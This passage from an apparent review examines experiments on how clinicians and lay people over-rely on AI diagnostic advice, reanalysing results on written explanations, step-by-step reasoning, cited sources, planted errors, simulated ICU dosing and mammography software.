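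The overall agreement rates suggest that written explanations raised agreement with the AI's wrong answers more than with its right ones, the opposite of what one would hope for from an aid to judgement. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, and 63.8% of the time on average with the other displays. If text made them accept wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and 30% of all answers were wrong, that accounts for roughly 2 of the 3.5 extra points of agreement. The rest would come from the 70% of cases where the AI was right, in which agreement would have risen by about 2 points. This is only approximate, because it combines an overall agreement rate with estimates from a statistical model.

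Some of the "wrong" advice may also have been debatable, so a participant who agreed with the AI on a borderline X-ray was not necessarily misled. The three radiologists agreed only moderately with each other, even after Kayser and colleagues had removed cases where one radiologist called a finding definitely present and another called it not present.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a larger experiment on skin disease that included people with no medical training. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title on 4 August 2026.

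In one part of the study, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Each person saw the AI's answer with one of four additions: its confidence, a heatmap, three similar images that shared the suggested diagnosis, or a written explanation. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first.

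GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it their own classifier's diagnosis and asked for the reasons in short bullet points, listing only the signs it was certain of. As in the X-ray experiment, the text justified an answer that had already come from another source. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident.

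With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, which people mistook for cancer less often. Accuracy on these moles rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

The last column of this table applies the break-even formula, l / (g + l), to the gains and losses that Xu and colleagues measured.

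| Shown with the AI's answer | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 61% |

These figures come from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same gain and loss for written explanations, rounded to 13% and 21%.

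The written explanation increased the gain by more than half and the loss by nearly half. The break-even accuracy fell only slightly, from 63% to 61%, so the text did little to help people tell good advice from bad and mainly made them follow the AI more. The other two explanations had a similar but smaller effect.

The size of the difference is uncertain, because about 80 people saw each display in each reading order and each person saw only two wrong AI answers. Neither the extra gain from text nor the extra loss was statistically significant on its own. However, whether the AI was right changed accuracy by 34.5 points with text and 23.2 points without it, a statistically significant difference of 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). The two-point difference in break-even accuracy is far too small to support a conclusion.

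Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes a senior member of the team saying that the model hurts performance more when wrong than it helps when right. This is true of every row in the table, partly because people who start with about 70% of answers right have 70 points to lose and only 30 to gain. If their unaided accuracy was similar on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong, then with text they corrected, on balance, about 44% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong. With confidence only, the figures are 28% and 21%. Even lay people were somewhat more likely to follow good advice than bad, perhaps because some of the AI's mistakes were noticeable.

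The written explanation was the best display by average accuracy alone. Compared with the bare answer, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so it improves the average whenever the AI is right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time. Any AI worth using would be more accurate than that. If losing one right answer again counts as much as gaining three, the threshold rises to about 80%, close to the 83% accuracy of the AI in the experiment. The direction of the error also matters to someone deciding whether to show a mole to a doctor, because false reassurance about a melanoma can do far more harm than a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary appointment.

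Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more with text than with a heatmap. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was good, they lost 12 points more with text (95% confidence interval 1 to 23). These situations correspond to the confusing and misleading cases in the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, which found differences in the same direction.

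In one photograph, the AI mistook a dysplastic naevus, a harmless mole with an irregular appearance, for a melanoma. According to the written explanation, the mole's two halves did not match. Participants had learned in the tutorial that such asymmetry is a sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues judge that the text wrongly fitted the mole's unusual features to the criteria for melanoma, in a way that a lay person would find believable. They report that across the experiment, the written explanations rarely described signs that were absent but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

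### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice. Their task was much harder. They saw 12 photographs of skin disease, with no patient history, and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. The main measure was top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the physician's list was correct.

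The AI raised top-1 accuracy by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays, and no change was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's errors, and both university accounts of the study repeat this conclusion.

However, the physicians' unaided top-1 accuracy was only 11.5%. Assuming they did about as well on the cases the AI got wrong as on the rest, copying every wrong answer would have lowered their accuracy by at most about 11.5 points. If they had given up 30% of their right answers, as the lay people who read written explanations did, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.5 points.

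The experiment could not have detected a fall of that size. Only about half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, and each saw two or three wrong AI answers. That makes roughly 190 decisions, and the physician's initial answer would have been right in about 20 of them, or around five for each display. When the AI was wrong, physicians did an estimated 2.8 points better with text than with the AI's answer alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better.

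Accuracy also doesn't capture a kind of over-reliance that was probably common in this task. If a physician first diagnosed a case of Lyme disease as psoriasis, then switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis of atopic dermatitis, their score would stay the same even though they had followed bad advice. Counting how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would reveal this, much as Harada and colleagues counted matches with their AI's list.

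The physicians also weren't especially good at using the AI when it was right. Copying it every time would have given them a top-1 accuracy of about 79%, but they reached only about 33%. The share of cases with a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so some physicians listed the right diagnosis second or third. People who are slow to put the AI's answer first will resist many of its mistakes because they are cautious about all advice, rather than because they are good at spotting errors.

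Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone, which raised their top-1 accuracy by 25.8 points. With a written explanation the gain was 17.7 points, but this difference could be due to chance. Written explanations seemed to help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, written explanations made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less well.

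### Seeing the AI's answer first

The physicians had already committed to a diagnosis when their resilience was measured. To study reading order, Xu and colleagues counted "deferential" participants, meaning those whose only correct final answers were on cases that the AI also got right. When the AI's answer came first, the share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes this as particularly strong deference.

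With about 19 physicians in each group, a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. This gives reason to doubt that physicians are immune to persuasive text, but it does not reliably measure how far such text sways them. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders for either lay people or physicians. This is unsurprising when the AI is usually right, because extra deference helps in most cases and hurts in a few.

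The label "deferential" can also apply to people who don't defer to the AI but lack the knowledge to get its hard cases right. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would have about a 78% chance of getting two given cases wrong, and would then count as deferential. For a lay person with 70% accuracy on moles, the chance is about 9%.

This also affects the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with (among lay people, 65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues take it to mean that the users who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may well be right, but weaker participants would be more likely to be labelled deferential even if everyone trusted the AI equally.

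### Expertise, task and timing

In both experiments, written explanations made at least some users follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. The results seem to differ for medically trained users. Written explanations misled the doctors and students reading X-rays, but the physicians diagnosing skin disease did not do measurably worse with them.

Expertise could explain part of this. The X-ray readers ranged from medical students to trainee radiologists, and many had less experience than the primary care physicians. The best evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave 320 medical students the same skin-disease task as the physicians. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Because the "deferential" label partly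 measures knowledge, these differences could arise because experienced clinicians know the right answer more often, rather than because they are more sceptical of the AI. Either would protect the patient equally well.

The difference between the tasks matters at least as much. The X-ray readers only had to say whether the AI's finding was present, so they were correct whenever they rejected a wrong answer, and every instance of over-reliance lowered their score. In the skin-disease task, a physician who rejected the AI's wrong answer still had to find the right one among hundreds of possibilities, and usually could not.

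The timing of the AI's advice also differed. The X-ray readers saw the AI's answer and explanation together with the image, whereas the physicians whose accuracy held steady gave their own diagnosis first. More physicians appeared to defer to the AI when they saw its answer and a written explanation at the start.

Medical training alone was not enough to protect the X-ray readers from over-relying on the AI, and the evidence that experience protects primary care physicians is weak. A fairer test would give students, physicians and specialists the same yes-or-no questions and vary whether they answer before or after seeing the AI's output. It would use cases that most of them get right unaided, so that the physicians start with enough correct answers to show whether faulty AI makes them less accurate.

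## Step-by-step reasoning and cited sources

In the experiments on X-rays and moles, the written explanations justified answers that a separate image classifier had already given. A clinician who asks a language model about a case gets both the diagnosis and the reasons from the same system. Many such systems also show their reasoning steps or cite sources. Either could make a mistake easier to catch, because the clinician can compare a step with the scan, or a cited guideline with the answer.

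### Reasoning in steps

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought, began as a way to get better answers. A developer asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its conclusion. These steps can change the conclusion because the model generates each word from the text so far.

The same text can serve as an explanation, but it may not be faithful. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite earlier work in which a model's reasoning justified a decision but left out information the decision depended on. Lack and colleagues add that many users see only a summary of the steps, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a status label such as "analysing". A radiologist can still check an unfaithful step against the scan.

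*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such reasoning on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for the same 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

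A control group of 24 radiologists had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a bare answer (24 radiologists), a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each (30), or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis (23), though the bare answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason. The researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

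Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare answer (0.3 to 14.2). Compared with the control group, radiologists were 5.0 points more accurate with the bare answer and 2.5 points more accurate with the ranked list, but neither difference was significant.

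Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors, but their results do not support this when right and wrong advice are considered separately. If the conclusion held, it would be some of the best evidence that explanations work as a safeguard, because the participants were specialists and the errors were real.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Bare answer | Ranked list |
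|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI's (first) diagnosis was right | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.4% | 30.6% | 80.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation | No such cases | 25.0% | 63.3% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.8% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 94.0% | 81.2% | 75.0% |

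"Followed" here means that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's. Nobody recorded the radiologists' diagnoses before they saw the AI's, so the matches include some that would have occurred without any AI.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the AI's answer about as often with step-by-step reasoning as without it. Calculated from the percentages and group sizes, the counts were 28 of 92 decisions with the reasoning and 22 of 72 without it. There is no sign that the reasoning reduced over-reliance, but with so few decisions, the experiment could have missed a change of about 14 percentage points in either direction.

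The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare answer seems to come entirely from cases where the AI was right. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning gave the same correct diagnosis as the AI in about 340 of their 460 decisions (73.9%), compared with about 320 of 480 (66.7%) for those shown the bare answer. These figures are calculated from the published percentages. The 7.2-point difference equals the overall difference in accuracy.

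About 4.6 of those 7.2 points come from the AI being right on one more case when it reasoned in steps. The other 2.6 come from radiologists following correct diagnoses more often, in about 92% of cases instead of 89%. That increase was mainly in cases where the explanation was wrong, which looks more like radiologists being persuaded than checking the reasoning, although following the AI was the right decision in those cases.

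The extra right answer may have been luck, because Spitzer and colleagues used a setting that makes GPT-4's output partly random. On a second run, it might have scored differently in either format. After they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists' odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare answer. This is evidence that the format itself affected accuracy, but it doesn't show that radiologists caught more errors. In another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level.

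Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the bare answer and 77.6% with no AI. The reasoning had no significant advantage, but they point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the format mattered most.

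Another limitation is that the AI was almost certainly right on every case in the analysis. The percentages fit a set of just eight cases, and radiologists with the ranked list followed wrong diagnoses so often that they could hardly have reached 95.8% accuracy if the AI had been wrong on even one. The analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about whether radiologists catch the AI's errors.

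Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came as a ranked list, so this comparison gives more support to the conclusion of Spitzer and colleagues. But they followed wrong advice just as rarely when it came as a bare answer, which suggests that the list was unusually harmful rather than that the reasoning was unusually protective. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so physicians stop considering others. This would explain why radiologists chose something from the list, but not why so many chose the first item. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the second was right.

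Radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so their ratings did not reveal the problem with the list. Researchers could test the effect of showing the reasoning more cleanly by having the model work through each case once, then showing some radiologists the whole text and others only the final answer. Because both groups would see the same answers, any difference between them would come from seeing the steps.

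### Checking an answer against its sources

A cited source seems easier to check than a line of reasoning because it exists independently of the model. The assistant built by Chanda and colleagues first fetches the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question. If the search software classes them as insufficient, it rewrites the query and tries again, for up to three rounds. A language model, Llama-4 Scout, then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

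The 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on diagnosis and treatment. They answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and its cited passages. They marked whether each passage supported that answer, then kept or changed their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one doing worse.

The published counts are detailed enough to separate the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

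| | Decisions | Right unaided | Right with the assistant | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 644 | 473 (73.4%) | 577 (89.6%) | +16.1 points |
| Assistant wrong | 92 | 48 (52.2%) | 31 (33.7%) | −18.5 points |
| All | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) | +11.8 points |

By the break-even formula, an assistant with these effects does more good than harm if it is right more than about 53% of the time, and this one was right 87.5% of the time. Physicians would have scored even higher if they had copied its answer to every question, and so would the radiologists who saw GPT-4's answers.

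Some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question, because every physician answered alone first. The questions also favoured the assistant. Chanda and colleagues drew them only from the 45.5% of their full set for which the search software had classed the evidence as sufficient.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The physicians' behaviour differed sharply according to whether they thought at least one passage supported the assistant's answer.

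| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance rate | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when none did. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate at which they kept their right answer are 17% to 53% with such a passage and 79% to 100% without one. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the intervals are far apart, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the counts are small.

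It is harder to say whether the citations caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign perceived support at random. If a question has a wrong option that closely resembles the right one, a passage about their shared features will seem to support either, and the physician will probably feel unsure. That physician might have switched to the assistant's answer even without a passage. Physicians also rated the sources after seeing the answer, so some may have been persuaded by the answer itself and then judged its sources generously.

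In both examples, the ratings would identify the wrong answers that were already persuasive, though the citations had not made them more persuasive. Testing whether the citations did harm would require a group that saw the same answers without citations, and there was no such group. The resistance rate was 64.6% across all 48 cases in which the physician was first right and the assistant wrong, but it might have been higher or lower without citations.

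Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but they also write that displaying citations made incorrect answers look grounded, which their design cannot show. They propose a better experiment, in which right and wrong answers would each appear with sources that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, or with no sources.

Sources that merely match the topic probably cause some harm. For example, an assistant might wrongly diagnose rosacea in a patient whose red cheeks are a sign of lupus, and cite an accurate textbook description of rosacea. A doctor who checks the citation will find that rosacea does cause red cheeks, and may feel that the diagnosis has been checked, even though the passage cannot establish that this patient has rosacea.

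Perceived support was somewhat informative. In the 219 decisions where only one of the two, the physician's first answer or the assistant's, was right, the assistant was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support it and 67% of the time when none did. Physicians were right to give more weight to answers that seemed well supported, but they were too dismissive of the others. When no citation seemed supportive and they kept their own answer, they kept 23 right answers and 33 wrong ones.

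Citations could be either safer or more dangerous in ordinary use than in the experiment. The software highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so physicians judged the text without knowing how authoritative its source was. They also had to rate every passage, whereas a busy clinician may not open the citation, in which case it can only act as a sign of authority. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check a source, though clinicians may be more careful with patients than people are with web searches.

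Other research on citations has focused more on trust. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) compared ChatGPT with a chatbot that showed references and previews of the source text. Thirty urologists assessed both across ten rounds of cancer cases and preferred the second for accuracy, trust and ease of checking sources. Their preference was well founded, because the second chatbot's recommendations were correct more often (73% against 50%) and 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or did not exist.

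*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of advice on cancer treatment, also reports greater trust. More trust is useful if the advice is usually right, but it doesn't show that clinicians can spot a wrong recommendation. Better citations could even make a wrong answer harder to notice. A doctor has an obvious reason to doubt an answer if a cited reference turns out not to exist, but not if it is a real guideline on the right disease.

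### Wrong advice to physicians with AI training

Even if neither reasoning nor citations reliably expose errors, clinicians who learn how language models fail might still catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised trial that Sánchez describes in the review of clinical reasoning. The trial's 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

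Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. One group received the recommendations unchanged, and the other received them with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with advice containing planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points overall (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

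These averages include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three altered cases was about 28 points for the overall score and 37 points for the leading diagnosis. Physicians who saw an obvious error may also have trusted the sound advice less, in which case the averages include some harm from distrust.

Because the comparison group had error-free AI advice, the trial has no unaided baseline. The closest available is from an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which 58 physicians with AI training scored 42.6% on average with conventional resources alone and 71.4% when they could also use a language model.

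By the same rough arithmetic, physicians in the later trial scored about 60% on the cases with planted errors, well above 42.6%. The two trials had different participants and may have used different cases, so this doesn't show that bad advice helped. The scoring also gave credit for sensible next steps, which a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis might still contain. But the comparison suggests that much of the 14-point difference could come from help that the second group never received.

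The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to a chatbot's errors. It cannot show whether the course made them more resistant, since everyone had taken it. It also does not show how much the model's reasons mattered, because no group saw the same wrong diagnoses without the reasons.

### Stronger models

None of these three experiments used a model that is now among the best. Spitzer and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, although their radiologists took part in late 2025. The trial with planted errors used advice from ChatGPT-4o. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a hospital can run it on its own computers, which matters when the questions contain patient data.

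Stronger models make fewer mistakes. GPT-5 correctly answered 80.5% of the questions that Chanda and colleagues wrote from recent case reports, compared with 62.2% for Llama 4 using the same search software. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. GPT-5.6-Sol led on every part of the evaluation when Bokov and colleagues compared eight model set-ups on difficult published cases.

In the same evaluation, report quality depended more on the choice of model than on whether the model had to follow a structured reasoning format. Bokov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prompts that imitated physicians' reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, particularly in stronger models. Many current models work through intermediate steps before answering, whether or not the user sees them. If a model gives the same answer whether its steps are hidden or displayed, the 4.6 points that GPT-4's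 extra correct case contributed would disappear, leaving only the effect of the displayed text on the reader.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the ranked list might also work better with a more accurate model. The list reduced radiologists' accuracy when its first diagnosis was wrong, but radiologists who used it were as accurate as any others on the eight cases where the AI was almost certainly right. For patients whom a more accurate model still misdiagnosed, however, radiologists would be using the display they were least likely to overrule.

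It is unclear whether clinicians would find a stronger model's remaining errors easier or harder to catch. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the team that ran the one in Pakistan, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again showed AI-trained physicians, 72 in this case, errors planted in three of six cases. Both groups saw these errors because the trial tested a warning display. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the model's own, which would come with reasoning that leads up to them and sources that appear to agree.

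## Eye tracking, simulated wards and deployed systems

Most experiments so far took place at a screen, with no patient present. The much smaller body of evidence from more realistic settings comes mainly from a simulated intensive care ward, a few eye-tracking measurements, and registries of mammograms that radiologists read between 1998 and 2009. None of it measures over-reliance on a modern diagnostic tool in ordinary use.

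### Unsafe advice at the bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a London simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and could revise the prescription. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. For each doctor, four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

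The doctors also said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones.

The study's abstract gives a higher figure of 92% for unsafe advice, which also counts doctors who let the recommendation through but asked for a senior opinion. That is generous, because doctors had already asked for one in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice. The percentages imply that doctors let 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through and asked for help with seven of those 13, which is close to the 57% rate at which they asked for help after unsafe advice in general. There is therefore little sign that doctors who missed the danger sensed something was wrong, although 13 cases are very few.

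Doctors who reject an unsafe dose recommendation may still move towards it, much as the pathologists did with wrong estimates of tumour cells. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their noradrenaline dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Among the half of the doctors with eye-tracking data, the final dose was still 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendation and 0.04 away from the safe one. If the changes were all towards the advice, doctors moved about a fifth of the way in both cases. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded averages, but Festor and colleagues also found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice.

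A colleague's intervention did not correct any errors. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's decision to accept or stop it. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had first decided to stop the unsafe recommendation but then accepted it. Probably only about six doctors had accepted it at first and so had an error to correct, and none of them changed their minds. A real nurse who noticed a dangerous dose would not be following a script, so this is weak evidence of how often nurses catch such errors on a ward.

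### Where the doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of the same 38 doctors, those for whom the eye-tracking glasses worked. Because it examines the same experiment in more detail, it does not independently confirm the earlier results.

The doctors looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. They did not look significantly more at the explanations (an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice). Nor did they look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after seeing unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the doctors made no outward effort to work out why the advice might be wrong.

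Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all the extra attention to the recommendation itself. However, if 94 and 75 are averages for each of the four explanations, the explanations received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly 30%. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect a difference here. The data are compatible with either no extra interest in the explanations or a moderate increase.

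The explanations could not have revealed much about safety either, because for a given patient they were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. They described how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most influential pieces of patient data, and the three most influential past cases. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether they helped, harmed or made no difference.

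The doctors probably caught most of the unsafe doses at a glance, by comparing them with the doses they had just chosen. They still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and these ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations.

The 83% figure should not carry over to diagnosis. A tenfold overdose looks wrong to any intensive-care doctor, whereas a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia usually looks plausible. Festor and colleagues say that using extreme doses may have made doctors seem better at stopping bad advice than they are. Sepsis dosing also has no agreed right answer, which may be why doctors stopped so many safe recommendations. The partial drift towards bad advice seems more likely to carry over, since it also appeared in pathology.

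A simulated ward can also test diagnosis. In *Human-AI teaming*, 180 doctors and nurses worked in 45 teams with an AI agent to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a life-threatening condition. A trial that gave some teams a wrong AI diagnosis and others no AI would be a much better guide to practice than a study of noradrenaline doses.

### Looking again without seeing the error

One eye-tracking experiment does concern diagnosis, though at a screen. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), Han, Ouyang and colleagues asked 56 medical students, residents and attending physicians whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI gave the wrong answer on six. Half the participants could open an "evidence card", which named a region to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets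 the ribs.

This is close to what the verification account recommends, because the card sent readers back to the image instead of giving another argument for the AI's answer. The table gives the results for X-rays the AI got wrong.

| | No evidence card | Evidence card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze shifts between the AI's answer and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
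| Accepted the wrong answer without any recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the wrong answer | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The card clearly changed where people looked, but its effect on their answers is uncertain. The last row amounts to 95 correct rejections out of 168 with the card and 86 out of 168 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, even if each person's six answers are treated as independent. Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved diagnosis. The third row is biased in the card's favour, because opening the card counted as a check.

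Participants rejected the AI's wrong answers about half the time, as expected from guessing, with or without the card. Some of these X-rays may have been difficult to read, but the experiment didn't measure how well participants read them without the AI. The correct answers came from the labels in a public dataset, and some of those labels may have been wrong where the AI was right.

The mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had a similar result. Click records showed that radiologists usually opened the heatmaps, but they made no fewer errors. In both experiments, people used the explanation and looked at the image. They seem to have had difficulty judging what they saw, and an explanation that only directs the eye does not help much with that.

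### Computer-aided detection in ordinary practice

The largest body of evidence from routine care concerns older mammography software that marks suspicious spots. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, even though there was already evidence that it did not help.

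In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after the change, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) gives the researchers' estimate that each additional cancer found with the software came with 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. Madden Yee's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (2011) reported that a larger study by Fenton, covering 1.6 million mammograms, again found lower specificity and no gain in sensitivity for invasive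 cancer.

The fall in specificity means about 30 extra false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Software of this kind produced roughly 2,000 to 4,000 false marks per 1,000 women, so perhaps one false mark in a hundred led to an extra recall. Radiologists therefore dismissed nearly all the false marks, but there were so many that the software still did harm.

Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, when mammograms were digital and radiologists had more experience with the software. They compared 495,818 mammograms read using the software with 129,807 read without it. Specificity was almost the same (91.6% with, 91.4% without), and so was the cancer detection rate. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

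More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. If the software caused the whole difference, it led them to miss about one extra cancer in every 3,000 mammograms. This agrees with the experiments by Alberdi and colleagues and Povyakalo and colleagues, in which software made some readers miss cancers.

Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, which came from a subgroup. Nobody assigned mammograms at random, so radiologists may have used the software more often on difficult images or at particular clinics. More importantly, the registries did not record what the software had marked. Radiologists may have missed cancers because the software left them unmarked, which would be over-reliance, or they may only have lost time to false marks. A reader study by Taplin and colleagues supports the first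 possibility, because radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them. But lesions that software misses may also be harder for people to recognise.

These studies are a poor guide to the size of the effect today, because the old software made far more false marks than a useful modern tool would and explained nothing about a mark beyond its position. They are better evidence that a tool can look good on selected cases, win approval and spread across a country before anyone finds out how it affects readers' accuracy.

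### What ordinary records leave out

There is little evidence on how clinicians respond when newer diagnostic AI is wrong in routine use. Hospitals may know how often a tool was wrong and how often the final report agreed with it, but these two rates are not enough to measure over-reliance.

Suppose two hospitals each use an AI on 1,000 X-rays. In both, the AI is wrong on 50 and the radiologist's final report repeats its mistake on 20. At the first hospital, the radiologists would have made 18 of those 20 mistakes anyway, so the AI caused two. At the second, they would have made only five, so the AI caused 15. The two sets of records would be identical, because neither hospital stored what the radiologists thought before they saw the AI's answer.

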